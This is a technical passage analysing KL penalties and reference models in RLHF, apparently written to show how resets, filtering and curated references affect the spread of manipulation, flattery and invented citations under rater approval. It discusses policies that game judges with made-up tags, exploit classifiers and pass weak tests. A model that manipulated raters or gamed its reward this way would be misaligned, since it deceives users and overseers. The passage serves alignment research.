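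More frequent resets widen the gap between the total recorded divergence and the policy's distance from the original. The divergence between two nearby policies shrinks roughly with the square of the distance between them, so dividing the same change into more steps makes the total smaller. Thirty rounds at β = 2 end at exactly the same policy as three rounds at β = 0.2, because each round adds a tenth as much to the log odds. The recorded divergences then add up to only about 0.2 nats, while the distance from the original is still 10.0. A developer who raised β tenfold and ran ten times as many rounds would therefore record very little divergence, but the policy would drift just as far. Also recording the distance to a frozen copy of the original would reveal the drift.

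Making the behaviour rarer in the original reference delays its spread only slightly. In this example, each tenfold reduction delays it by less than half a round. If the original reference produced it once in a billion responses, the behaviour would appear in 33% of responses after four rounds and 99% after five.

The same arithmetic applies when the rounds are months apart. A developer may fine-tune a model on user feedback, release it, and then use the released model as both the starting point and the reference for the next version. Each release is then a round, even if every training run uses a fixed reference and a reasonable β.

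Developers who reset the reference to the latest policy each round usually also collect new comparisons and train a new reward model. The exponents then add up, so the policy after i rounds is π_0 × exp( (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_i)/β ), rescaled. Errors specific to one reward model partly cancel in that sum, but a bias that raters show in every round does not. Over four rounds, independent errors with a typical size of 0.1 add up to about 0.2, while a steady bias of 0.1 towards flattery adds up to 0.4. Retraining the reward model is therefore a better remedy for gibberish, which scores well only under a particular reward model, than for flattery, which also sways the people who label the new comparisons.

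### Keeping some weight on the original

The combined anchor behaves differently over many rounds. Suppose that each round takes the last round's policy as π_t and solves the problem perfectly. If s is the amount by which a behaviour's log odds have risen above the original's, then

new s = (1 − w) × old s + Δ/β.

When w = 0, this is the ordinary reset, and s grows without limit. For any w > 0, s settles at Δ/(wβ), because once the policy stops changing, the penalty for leaving π_t has no effect and only the penalty for leaving π_0 remains, with strength wβ.

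In the example with one manipulative response in a million, equal weights on the two anchors would raise the share of manipulative responses to 0.015% after the first round, 0.18% after the second and 0.63% after the third, and the share would never pass 2.2%. A fixed reference with β = 0.1 gives the same ceiling. With w = 0.1, the ceiling matches that of a fixed reference with β = 0.02, a penalty too weak to stop the behaviour, so the method limits drift only if wβ is large enough.

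This limit follows from He and colleagues' formula, though they designed it to balance the protection against reward hacking that comes from staying near the initial model with the stable updates that come from staying near the current one. They report better alignment and stability than standard RLHF and online preference methods. The formula is attractive to someone worried about manipulation because keeping a permanent share of the original model bounds the total drift, which neither the hard nor the soft update does.

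### Dropping the penalty altogether

As the number of rounds i grows, β/i approaches zero, so training without a KL penalty is the limiting case of resetting the reference. The same result follows from the gradient of the KL divergence, which is zero when the policy equals the reference because the divergence is at its minimum there. If a developer resets the reference after every gradient step, the penalty has no effect on the update, and training is identical to training with β = 0.

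Even without the KL penalty, PPO and related algorithms restrain the policy through clipping, which stops rewarding further change in a response's probability once the change within a batch passes a set percentage. Much like a frequently updated reference, clipping limits the size of each step from the latest policy but not the total distance the policy moves during training.

According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 removed the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while those of Kimi K2 kept one. Huang and colleagues list DeepSeek's published procedures and ProRL among the methods that reset the reference, and add that Kimi K1.5 and K2 update theirs without an explicit KL term. The Kimi method trains the policy so that β times the log ratio of new to old probability matches a response's reward minus the average reward. The old probability comes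 from the latest policy, so the reference changes every round. A reader could easily miss the KL penalty because it is not a separate term in the loss.

Liu and colleagues argue that removing the penalty suits models that have had no supervised fine-tuning, but that a model which already reasons coherently benefits from keeping a small one. They set β to just 0.0001. If a correct answer earns 1 point more than a wrong one, the formula for the ideal policy multiplies the correct answer's odds by exp(10,000) in a single round. Their algorithm rescales rewards, so this figure is only a rough guide, but a penalty this small can influence the course of training without meaningfully limiting the final policy. That is reasonable when rewards can be checked, but a developer who uses the same method to train on human approval takes on a different risk.

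In the ideal case, neither resetting the reference nor shrinking the penalty to zero changes the relative odds of responses that raters score equally. Real training is noisier and can shift those odds by accident. A fixed reference pulls them back towards their starting value, whereas a reset makes the shifted odds the new reference. We should therefore expect habits that raters don't detect to drift more when the reference is updated, though none of the experiments below measured this.

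### The case for updating

Resetting the reference can increase good behaviour through the same arithmetic that can increase manipulation. In the example with bluffs and honest admissions, one round of training at β = 0.2 with the narrow reference raised admissions only to 2%. With resets, admissions reach 20% after the second round, 75% after the third and 97% after the fourth. A developer who trusts the raters but distrusts the starting model therefore has a good reason to move the reference.

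Another argument for resetting the reference is that the updates in direct preference optimisation shrink during training. Gorbatovski and colleagues connect this to a known fault of the method, in which the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answers often fall while probability moves to text unlike anything in the data. They suggest that once this has begun, the flattened loss makes it hard to reverse. A reset makes the policy and the reference agree again, which returns the updates to their full size.

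Their experiments support updating, though unevenly. On two datasets, one of dialogues and one of summaries, they compared each method with its fixed-reference version at three model sizes, using GPT-4 to pick the better of two outputs for 500 prompts. Hard updates won more often than they lost in 15 of 18 comparisons, but soft updates did so in only 10 of 18. The differences were larger with Llama 3 8B. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions that corrects for length, TR-DPO with hard updates scored 27.7%, compared with 18.2% for the fixed reference. The 18.2% comes from another group's paper, whose set-up Gorbatovski and colleagues copied, so small differences in training may account for some of the gap.

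Gorbatovski and colleagues also plotted quality against distance from the SFT model, using GPT-4 to score responses to 150 provocative prompts for coherence, correctness, detail, helpfulness and harmlessness. Close to the SFT model, fixed and moving references did equally well. Further away, quality fell sooner with a fixed reference, and the moving reference reached a higher peak at a greater distance. They conclude that lowering β is not enough to get the same result. They had set out to let the policy move further from the SFT model because they considered distance harmless if the scores improve, a view that depends on how reliable the scores are.

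ProRL provides weaker evidence about the reference itself. Its developers found that the penalty increasingly dominated the loss and slowed learning. When they extended the first run, scores on competitive programming problems dropped sharply, and resetting the reference restored progress. The finished model improved on its starting point by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. But each reset also cleared the optimiser's state, and some coincided with new data, a changed reward or more samples per prompt, any of which might have contributed to the gains.

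### Resets against a fixed penalty

Ackermann and colleagues made the most careful comparison, tuning β separately for each method. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. For summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR task), they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It labelled the comparisons used to train a smaller proxy reward model, and later judged the results. For general instructions, they used the AlpacaFarm dataset, with GPT-4.1-Nano as both labeller and judge.

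The table shows how often the judge preferred a model's output to the answer supplied with the dataset.

| Task and model | SFT model | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| TL;DR, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| TL;DR, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% |
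| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 20.6% | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 3B | 26.3% | 52.8% | 49.2% |

On summaries, resets helped three models a lot and the fourth not at all. On general instructions, they made almost no difference to the two smaller models and did worse with the largest. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole pipeline two more times for the 1.5B model. Resets beat the fixed penalty in one of the three runs and lost the other two, and the averages were practically equal, at 30.6% and 30.4%. For the 3B model, training with no penalty reached 44.2%, so resets fell between no penalty and a fixed one. We would expect that order from the β/i formula if distance from the SFT model was harmful.

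The comparison also casts some doubt on TR-DPO. Adding resets to direct preference optimisation changed the win rate on the summaries by −1.4 to +1.8 points, far less than the gains Gorbatovski and colleagues found with Llama 3.

The formula alone doesn't easily explain the gains on summaries. If resets only weakened the penalty, a fixed reference with a smaller β should do as well, but for Pythia 1B, no fixed β matched resets. Ackermann and colleagues then kept the original reference and lowered β to β/i in round i, which gives the same ideal policy as resets in every round. This schedule beat a constant β but still fell short of resets. In the comparison of β = 0.06 without resets and β = 0.3 with resets, the proxy rewards were similar around step 1,200, but the gold model scored the policy with resets considerably higher. This difference can only occur because real training stops short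 of the ideal optimum.

### Flat and sharp maxima

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the reward around the policy. A maximum is sharp if small changes to the policy make the reward drop quickly, and flat if they barely change it. Their argument assumes that similar responses have similar true quality, so if the proxy scores two nearly identical responses very differently, at least one score must be wrong. A policy at a sharp maximum produces many such pairs, which makes the proxy unreliable there.

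They make this precise with a lower bound on the proxy's error. Count the pairs of similar responses whose proxy scores differ by more than K, and let D be the most that their true rewards can differ. The proxy's loss in predicting preferences exceeds the best possible loss by at least

2 × ( σ(K) − σ(D) )² × the share of such pairs.

With K = 3 and D = 0.5, the product of the first two factors is about 0.22. If a tenth of all pairs are of this kind, the excess loss is at least 0.022, compared with a loss of 0.69 for random guessing.

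Ordinary gradient training has a mild tendency to drift towards flat regions, mostly after the reward has stopped rising. Resetting the reference creates many of these plateaus while the policy continues to improve. In a run with Pythia 1B, the gradient jumped after each reset and the reward rose quickly. Then the gradient shrank, the maximum became less sharp, and the proxy's error fell. Longer rounds worked better, which fits the explanation, but rounds of 400 steps required too much compute. A method that penalises large gradients directly, with no reference model, did even better on AlpacaFarm, winning 59.2% of comparisons at 3B.

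The theory covers policies that choose from a continuous range of actions, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that distance between texts is hard to define. More importantly, they warn that their method could favour "flat but incorrect maxima", although they saw none and know of no proxy that has them.

Human approval may well have flat regions where bad responses score highly. A meaningless string that happens to score highly is a sharp maximum, because changing a few tokens ruins it. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a small model against a language model judge without any penalty, it learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and made-up tags, which looks like a hack of this type. Flattery, however, still pleases after rewording, so there is a broad region of flattering responses with similar high scores, and nothing in training that favors flat regions would move the model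 out of it. The error bound also fails to capture one of the most common deceptions, replacing a true figure with an invented one. This barely changes the text or the rater's approval but greatly changes the answer's worth, so the proxy reward is flat even though the true reward changes steeply. This is an inference from the theory, and the experiments didn't test it.

These experiments also can't show whether resets make people more or less likely to believe something false, because every win rate in this comparison, like those for TR-DPO, comes from a model's judgments. The gold model labelled the training comparisons and then scored the results, so its blind spots count as true quality. A policy that had learned to bluff would gain from any judge that failed to detect the bluffing. The experiments are good evidence that resets can reduce the exploitation of a small reward model's quirks,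 but testing their effect on people's beliefs would require human judges with enough time and information to find out the truth.

### Coverage collapse and the guarantee of reaching the top

Huang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to prefer resets. They measure a model's coverage by the average number of samples needed to get a best-scoring response. If the model gives such a response to a prompt one time in five, that number is five. Since reinforcement learning can strengthen only the responses it samples, training should go faster when the number is small, and ideally the number stays small throughout training.

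With a fixed reference, the policy may lose coverage of the best response during training. Huang and colleagues construct a one-prompt problem in which the starting model needs at most six samples on average to find the best response. They then apply REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO and GRPO, with exact gradients, which removes sampling noise. The average reward rises steadily, but the probability of the best response first falls to an exponentially small value, and learning stalls for an exponentially long time before it recovers. They call this coverage collapse.

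A gradient step can make the best response less likely, as an invented example shows. Suppose the best response earns a reward of 1 and has a probability of 17%. A second response earns 0.95 and has a probability of 43%, and the remaining 40% is spread thinly over a thousand responses that earn 0. The average reward is about 0.58. A gradient step changes each response's logit in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average reward. This product is about 0.07 for the best response and 0.16 for the second. The second response's logit rises more because that response is more common, and since probabilities must sum to 1, the best response becomes slightly less likely.

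A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent the collapse in Huang and colleagues' problem. The penalty has to be on the order of ε for the policy to get within ε of the maximum reward, and a penalty that weak pulls the policy back noticeably only once the best response has become exponentially rare.

With resets, the developer can use a strong penalty in every round, which keeps each problem easy, and still make progress across rounds. If every round were solved exactly, the policy after T rounds would fall short of the maximum reward by at most

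β × log(C) / T,

where C is the starting model's coverage number. Huang and colleagues prove nearly the same bound, with log(2C), when each round is solved only approximately. For most prompts, the model also remains at least half as likely as the starting model to give a best response. For simplified versions of PPO and of the Kimi method, they show that the number of training steps then grows only polynomially with C and 1/ε.

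The theorem on collapse applies to one constructed problem. The guarantees on training steps assume a much simpler model than a neural network, with fixed features and rewards that are linear in those features. These results make it plausible that a fixed reference can slow learning badly, but they don't show how often it does.

In the theorems, the "best" response is the one with the highest reward, whatever the reward measures. If that response is manipulative, the same guarantee applies, and the coverage number is how many samples it takes to see a manipulative response. Huang and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it follows directly from their definitions. With C at one million and β at 0.2, the exact bound is 2.8/T, so after 30 rounds the policy would be within 0.1 points of the manipulative response's reward. Under a fixed reference, coverage collapse could even protect against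 manipulation if it happened to make the manipulative response too rare to learn. That protection is unreliable, since collapse could just as easily make the honest response too rare to learn.

For a behaviour this rare, however, the guarantee requires more precision than real training achieves. At C = 1,000,000 and T = 30, each round's policy would have to lie within about 4 trillionths of a nat of the ideal one. The behaviour might also not be sampled in time. With 256 responses per step and 200 steps per round, a developer would draw 51,200 samples before the first reset, which gives about a 5% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million behaviour. The three-round example therefore shows what is possible with resets, but an actual run might take longer or miss the behaviour entirely.

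Common habits with a slight advantage are not held back in this way. Suppose the original reference flatters in 5% of responses and flattery gains only 0.1 points, so raters prefer it in 52.5% of comparisons. With a fixed reference and β = 0.2, ideal training raises flattery to 8%. If the reference is reset each round, flattery appears in more than half of responses by the sixth round and in 89% by the tenth.

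## Whether a curated reference can exclude manipulation

Resetting moves the reference along with the policy as the ratings change it, whereas a curated reference stays fixed during training. The developer curates it beforehand, perhaps by filtering the demonstrations or the pretraining text, reweighting an existing model with a classifier, or combining several models. Each method is meant to lower the reference probability p of some kinds of manipulation, and we can calculate how much a given reduction helps.

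### What a filter is worth in nats

Suppose that curation removes a share s of a behaviour's probability, so that p falls to (1 − s)p. The KL cost of making the behaviour certain then rises by

log( 1/(1 − s) ).

If filtering cuts the reference policy's probability of manipulation by 99%, the KL divergence of a policy that always manipulates rises by 4.6 nats, whatever the probability was before. The penalty on that policy rises by 4.6β, so an extra 4.6β of reward from rater approval offsets the filtering. At β = 0.1 this is a reward difference of 0.46, which under the Bradley-Terry model means raters choose the manipulative response 61% of the time instead of 50%.

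The table is for a kind of manipulation with a reference probability of one in a thousand and an approval gain of 1. The last three columns show the share of responses that use this manipulation after ideal training.

| Share removed | Reference probability | Added cost | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0 | 13% | 95.7% | over 99.99% |
| 90% | 0.0001 | 2.3 nats | 1.5% | 69% | over 99.99% |
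| 99% | 0.00001 | 4.6 nats | 0.15% | 18% | 99.98% |
| 99.99% | 0.0000001 | 9.2 nats | 0.0015% | 0.2% | 98% |

At β = 0.1, a filter that removes 99% of the behaviour from the reference still leaves it in nearly a fifth of responses after fine-tuning. Removing 99.99% lowers that to 0.2%, about twice the rate in the unfiltered reference. At β = 0.05, even the 99.99% filter has almost no effect.

The share s is a share of probability under the finished reference, and it may differ a lot from the share of bad documents that the developer deleted. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues that language models can arrive at unsafe behaviour through reasoning and generalisation even when all their pretraining text is safe, and proposes also inserting regular safety reflections into the text. A developer therefore has to measure p in the reference itself.

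Manipulation is excluded at every β only if the reference policy gives it a probability of exactly zero. Language models don't give any token zero probability, because the softmax in their last step exponentiates each token's score, and an exponential is always positive. A developer can force a zero by blocking particular tokens or by discarding every response that fails an automatic check. This works for a slur or a malformed web address, but nobody has a list of tokens whose removal would prevent flattery.

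### Reweighting with a classifier changes the reward

A developer who has a classifier for manipulation can use it to alter the reference without retraining anything. Let w(y) be a weight between 0 and 1 that is small when the classifier suspects response y. The new reference is

π_new(y) = π_ref(y) × w(y) / W,

where W makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and averaging over the policy's responses gives

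KL(π || π_new) = KL(π || π_ref) − average of log w(y) + log W.

Since log W doesn't depend on the policy, the penalised objective becomes

average of [ r(y) + β log w(y) ] − β × KL(π || π_ref) + constant.

Training against a reference reweighted by w(y) is exactly the same as keeping the old reference and adding β log w(y) to the reward. A response with a weight of 0.01 loses 4.6β in reward.

If a developer later lowers β from 0.1 to 0.01, the deduction shrinks from 0.46 points to 0.046, even though the classifier's score and the approval gain haven't changed. Subtracting the classifier's score directly from the reward lets the developer set the size of the deduction independently of β, which seems plainly better.

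The policy can also exploit the classifier, which is in effect a second reward model with its own errors. If rewording a manipulative response raises its weight from 0.01 to 1, the response gains 0.46 points at β = 0.1, and training will favour such rewordings whenever the policy samples them.

The same identity applies to every curated reference, because w(y) can stand for any ratio of new to old probability. Under ideal training, filtering the demonstrations and retraining the SFT model is equivalent to adding β times the log of that ratio to the reward, so curation can't achieve anything that a suitable reward couldn't. It does let people other than the raters contribute their judgement without having to score the policy's outputs.

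### Combining several references

Several imperfect references may have different faults. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact blend for a weighted sum of divergences from any number of references K. The penalty towards both the initial and the current model, from the last section, was the case with two. With weights a_1 to a_K that add up to 1, the blend is proportional to

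π_1^(a_1) × π_2^(a_2) × … × π_K^(a_K),

a weighted geometric mean. If one reference gives a response a probability of zero, the blend does too, however likely the response is under the others. With the forward KL, which measures from the reference to the policy, the blend is an ordinary weighted average, and a response survives if any one reference allows it.

Suppose that reference A flatters in one in a million responses and invents evidence in 1% of them, and that reference B has these rates swapped. Each trick raises approval by 1, and β is 0.2. Training against either reference alone gives a policy that uses that reference's more common trick in about 60% of responses. If the references are otherwise alike, an equal geometric blend of them gives each trick a probability of about one in ten thousand, and after training the two tricks together make up about 3% of responses.

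Blending references doesn't help if one is cleaner in every respect. The geometric mean averages the KL penalties, so if flattery incurs a penalty of 13.8 nats under one reference and 4.6 under the other, it incurs about 9.2 under the blend. The developer would do better to use the first reference alone.

The exact solution replaces an approximation by Le and colleagues (2024), which used a weighted harmonic mean. For two references with equal weights, the harmonic mean before rescaling is never more than twice the smaller probability. For example, the harmonic mean of 1% and one in a million is about two in a million, while their geometric mean is one in ten thousand. Someone trying to exclude manipulation might therefore prefer the approximation, although neither team designed its method for this. Both means also suppress good behaviour that one reference lacks, such as admitting ignorance,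 and the harmonic mean suppresses it more.

### Restricting the reference to verified answers

Where a program can check answers, it can supply exact zeros. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces CoKL (correctness-conditioned KL), which compares the policy with the reference only on answers that pass the check. CoKL drops the parts of an ordinary KL penalty that cover the overall share of correct answers and the mixture among wrong ones, and measures the remaining part with the forward KL:

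reward − β × KL( reference's correct answers || policy's correct answers ).

If the reward is correctness itself, the best policy under CoKL is always correct and keeps the reference's proportions among correct answers. An ordinary KL penalty always leaves some errors. With a reference that is right half the time and β = 0.1, ideal training reaches 99.995% correct under the reverse KL, 95.2% under the forward KL and 100% under CoKL.

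The researchers wanted to stop models from forgetting. They trained three small Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on general chat, where a reward model scored the responses, and applied CoKL to mathematics prompts during the second stage. They scaled mathematics performance so that 100 was the level before chat training and 0 the level after chat training with no penalty. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 75 with CoKL and 26 with the usual reverse KL, at nearly equal chat scores. Most of this improvement came from switching from reverse to forward KL, since a forward KL over all answers scored 73.

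CoKL would do little against manipulation if the reward were approval, because it doesn't penalize wrong answers. A policy could replace almost all of its correct answers with persuasive wrong ones and still have a CoKL penalty of zero, as long as the remaining correct answers kept the same proportions relative to each other. CoKL also preserves the reference's distribution over correct answers, including any that contain invented citations.

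A developer could instead use the correct-only distribution as the reference in an ordinary reverse KL penalty. Every wrong answer would then have an infinite penalty, equivalent to a reward of minus infinity. This would exclude one kind of manipulation, arguing for answers that fail the check.

### Filtering the demonstrations

For most behaviours no such check exists, and curation means choosing which text the reference learns from. It is easiest to start with an SFT model's demonstrations because there are so few.

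*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested whether signals that predict how a dataset will change a model can also identify which rows to delete. On UltraChat, a public collection of chat data, the forecast-based filter led to the smallest increase in misalignment on a multiple-choice test across four models, though an ordinary classifier tied with it on one. The researchers also audited GPT-4.1 with Petri, a tool from Anthropic. The model's misalignment score rose by 0.13 with no filtering, 0.12 with the classifier, 0.09 with the forecast-based filter and 0.21 with a random half of the data deleted. Random deletion moved the score twice as far from the unfiltered result as the forecast-based filter did, so part of that filter's advantage may be noise.

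*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, to give *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) its full title, is more discouraging. It includes an experiment with on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes responses and learns from a teacher's probabilities for them. Here the teacher passed on misaligned behaviour. Before each update, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash remove student responses that looked incoherent or misaligned, which left 80–85% of them. After three epochs, the misalignment rates were:

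| | Llama | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 39.6% | 37.6% | 33.8% |
| Unfiltered | 39.3% | 36.8% | 34.4% |

Removing the visible cases made no meaningful difference. The researchers conclude that the teacher shifts the student's whole distribution instead of just reinforcing rare bad responses. A teacher's probabilities carry far more information than the text of a demonstration, so filtering human-written demonstrations may well work better. But a developer who distils a reference from a manipulative model and deletes the manipulative examples can't assume that the tendency is gone.

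### Removing knowledge from pretraining text

Filtering a pretraining corpus is a much larger job, and developers have several alternatives to deletion. According to *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Maini and colleagues' 2025 SafeLM project filtered data, rewrote unsafe documents as safer narratives, added examples of refusal and moral education, and tagged harmful content with a special token.

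Tagging lets a model learn what manipulation looks like while associating it with the tag. The developer then uses the model without the tag as the reference. As with filtering, if the labeller tags 99% of manipulative text and no honest text, manipulation becomes about a hundred times rarer in the untagged text. If the model learns the distinction exactly, the log-probability of manipulation under the reference falls by about 4.6 nats.

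The best evidence that deletion can have a lasting effect concerns scientific knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing text that could serve as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. Their stricter filter deleted any document containing at least two blocklisted terms, or 8.4% of the main corpus. A second version used a small classifier to restore harmless documents in the last phase of training.

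The filtered models scored at about chance on questions about the removed material when they couldn't compare the answer options, and the researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on the kind of text that had been removed, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The models resisted relearning it more than ten times longer than models with the best existing post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore any of the knowledge.

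However, the filtered models did well on the same kind of question when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that filtering works as well on dispositions as on precise facts. They tested models from Maini and colleagues' project and found that filtering toxic and harmful text did not consistently make them harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour. Two earlier studies had found that models trained on filtered text were sometimes easier to trick after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can be toxic, or try to comply with a harmful request, without any precise knowledge.

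### Changing a disposition through pretraining text

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether models behave badly partly because they are trained on so much text about AI systems behaving badly. Using the same model size and nearly the same amount of text as O'Brien and colleagues, they trained one model on unfiltered text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. The blocklist they used for this flagged 9.3% of the main corpus. They trained two more models on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in difficult situations. The AI systems took the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

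The researchers then posed 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option, on subjects including deception and sycophancy. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the main set but not those in the held-out set. The table gives the rate of misaligned choices before any post-training.

| Pretraining text | Main scenarios | Held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
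| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and doing both worked about as well as adding good examples alone. Filtering lowered the log odds of the misaligned choice by 0.6 to 0.9 nats, and adding aligned examples lowered them by 2.1 to 2.3. If these shifts carried over to a reference's behaviour in conversation, then at β = 0.1 an approval gain of less than 0.1 would cancel the effect of filtering, and a gain of about 0.2 would cancel the effect of the added examples.

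The effects survived some later training. After both models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with aligned examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model trained with misaligned examples also chose it less often than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest this may be because early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier to target in post-training. Adding the aligned examples only during the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so a developer could apply the method to an existing model. It lowered average scores on general abilities by 2 to 4 percentage points.

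These models chose between two written options in a single turn. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning and could not afford to repeat the training with different random seeds. Aligned pretraining also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data makes a model behave badly in general.

### What carries over to manipulation

Ordinary post-training is a weak test of a curated reference. Tice and colleagues' later training targeted misuse and toxicity, and did not reward the model for choosing the misaligned option. Training on approval may reward manipulation on every prompt where it works. At β = 0.1, an approval gain of 1 adds 10 nats to the log odds of manipulation, several times more than the aligned examples subtracted.

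*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two studies in which behaviours from pretraining proved harder to remove than behaviours learned later. Such persistence would help a developer who managed to build an honest disposition into the reference. But a habit of flattery learned from web text would persist just as much, and deleting flattering demonstrations at the supervised stage might do little to remove it.

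The success of filtering out biological knowledge probably carries over to specialised methods of deception. A model that has never read how fraudsters stage a romance scam over several weeks would have to invent the method. Most manipulation doesn't require such specialised knowledge. To flatter someone, a model only has to read the opinion in the user's message and agree with it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use whatever the prompt supplied. Inventing a citation requires knowing what citations look like, which no developer would filter out.

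Persuasion appears throughout novels, advertisements, political speeches and ordinary quarrels, so filtering it out would delete far more text than filtering out virology. The model also needs to recognise manipulation, because users will ask it whether an email is a scam or a salesman's argument is sound, and developers use models to judge other models' outputs. Tice and colleagues note that many of their aligned documents show an AI considering the bad option before rejecting it, whereas the model trained only on filtered text had few examples of either choice.

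To preserve the policy's knowledge of manipulation, a developer could filter only the reference's training data and start the policy from a model trained on unfiltered data. The KL penalty would then discourage discussing manipulation as well as practising it. For example, a useful warning about a scam may have to quote it. If the filtered reference's log probability for a 30-token quotation is lower than the policy's by 1 nat per token, the quotation adds 30 nats to the response's log ratio, which adds 3 to the penalty at β = 0.1. Tagging avoids much of this problem because the model still learns from the manipulative text, and the developer can include warnings that quote it among the untagged documents.

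### Curators who miss what raters miss

Whichever method a developer uses, somebody has to decide what counts as manipulation. If curators judge text as quickly as raters judge responses, they will delete clumsy manipulation and keep the effective manipulation that training amplifies.

Suppose that manipulation has a reference probability of one in a thousand. Crude manipulation, with an approval gain of 0.2, makes up 99% of it, and skilful manipulation, with a gain of 1, makes up the other 1%. Curators remove all the crude cases but notice none of the skilful ones. At β = 0.1, ideal training produces 18.6% manipulation without the filter and 18.1% with it, because training would rarely have produced the crude cases anyway.

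In one setting, Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved 65% of the trained model's wrong answers. If the same people had screened those answers for a new reference and reached the same verdicts, they would have removed 35% of them. This would have added 0.43 nats on average to the KL penalty on the wrong answers, but nothing to the penalty on the ones they had approved.

However, curators can spend longer on each example than raters can. An hour on each of 13,000 demonstrations comes to about six and a half working years, which a large developer can afford. An hour is enough to check quotations and look up sources, but it helps less in judging praise for a business plan whose merits won't be known for years. Curators can't review all the pretraining text themselves, since reading 550 billion tokens at 250 words a minute would take one person roughly 14,000 working years. They have to train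 a classifier on their own labels instead, and it reproduces their oversights.

The hours spent carefully filtering the reference might do more good if spent on rating responses. Suppose that quick raters choose a manipulative response over an honest one 73% of the time, which corresponds to an approval gain of 1, while careful raters choose it 5% of the time. If careful raters judge one comparison in ten and the reward model can't tell which, the gain falls to 0.68. At β = 0.1, that drop reduces manipulation as much as a filter that removes 96% of the behaviour from the reference. At β = 0.05, the effect of the better ratings doubles in nats, while the filter's effect stays the same.

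Checking outcomes is a better answer to the objection because it doesn't depend on anyone's impression. A curator can check whether a booking exists or a citation leads to a real paper. But the check has to be stricter than whatever persuades the raters. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, and filtering a reference with those tests would have kept the same misleading programs. Many questions, such as whether a lonely user should leave a job, also have no outcome that anyone can check in time.

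Curators can also delete by source or topic, so that they needn't recognise manipulation in each document. They might drop all advertising copy, or every review from a site known for fakes. Both O'Brien et al. and Tice et al. filtered by topic. This works only for manipulation that is concentrated in recognisable places. If 90% of a trick's probability comes from sources that curators can name, and deleting them removes exactly that much, the trick's log-probability under the reference falls by 2.3 nats. Flattery occurs in ordinary friendly conversation, so its log-probability would fall by less.

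Another option is the forecasting method, which selects rows by their predicted effect on the model instead of by a reader's impression of them. Its advantage in *Alignment Forecasting* was small, and it can only predict effects that people know how to measure.

### An imitator that assumes the worst

Cohen and colleagues prove that a policy can depart from what trusted people would do and incur little KL penalty when the reference only predicts those people. They also propose a reference that would in theory avoid this problem, which they call a pessimistic Bayesian imitator. It comes from earlier work by Cohen and two other researchers.

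Like the predictor in that theorem, the imitator assigns weights to many candidate models of the trusted people. It ranks the candidates by weight and treats one as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that candidate and all those above it. For each action, the pessimistic imitator uses the lowest probability that any plausible candidate gives, whereas an ordinary Bayesian predictor would average the candidates' probabilities.

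In this invented example, three candidates with equal weights are all plausible.

| Response | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 90% | 80% | 85% | 85% | 80% |
| Vague | 10% | 19% | 10% | 13% | 10% |
| Deceptive | 0% | 1% | 5% | 2% | 0% |

A policy that always deceives has a KL divergence of only 3.9 nats from the average of the candidates' probabilities. Its divergence from the minimum across plausible candidates is infinite, because one of them gives deception zero probability. The minimum probabilities add up to 90%, and the imitator asks a person for help in the remaining 10% of cases.

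The guarantee follows in one step. If the true model of the trusted people is among the plausible candidates, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than they do. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so for every policy

KL(policy || imitator) ≥ KL(policy || trusted people).

Every policy within b nats of the imitator is therefore also within b nats of the trusted people. If the trusted people never do something, the imitator gives it a probability of zero, and so does any policy with a finite divergence from the imitator. The true model stays among the plausible candidates with probability at least 1 − δ if α is smaller than δ times that model's initial weight.

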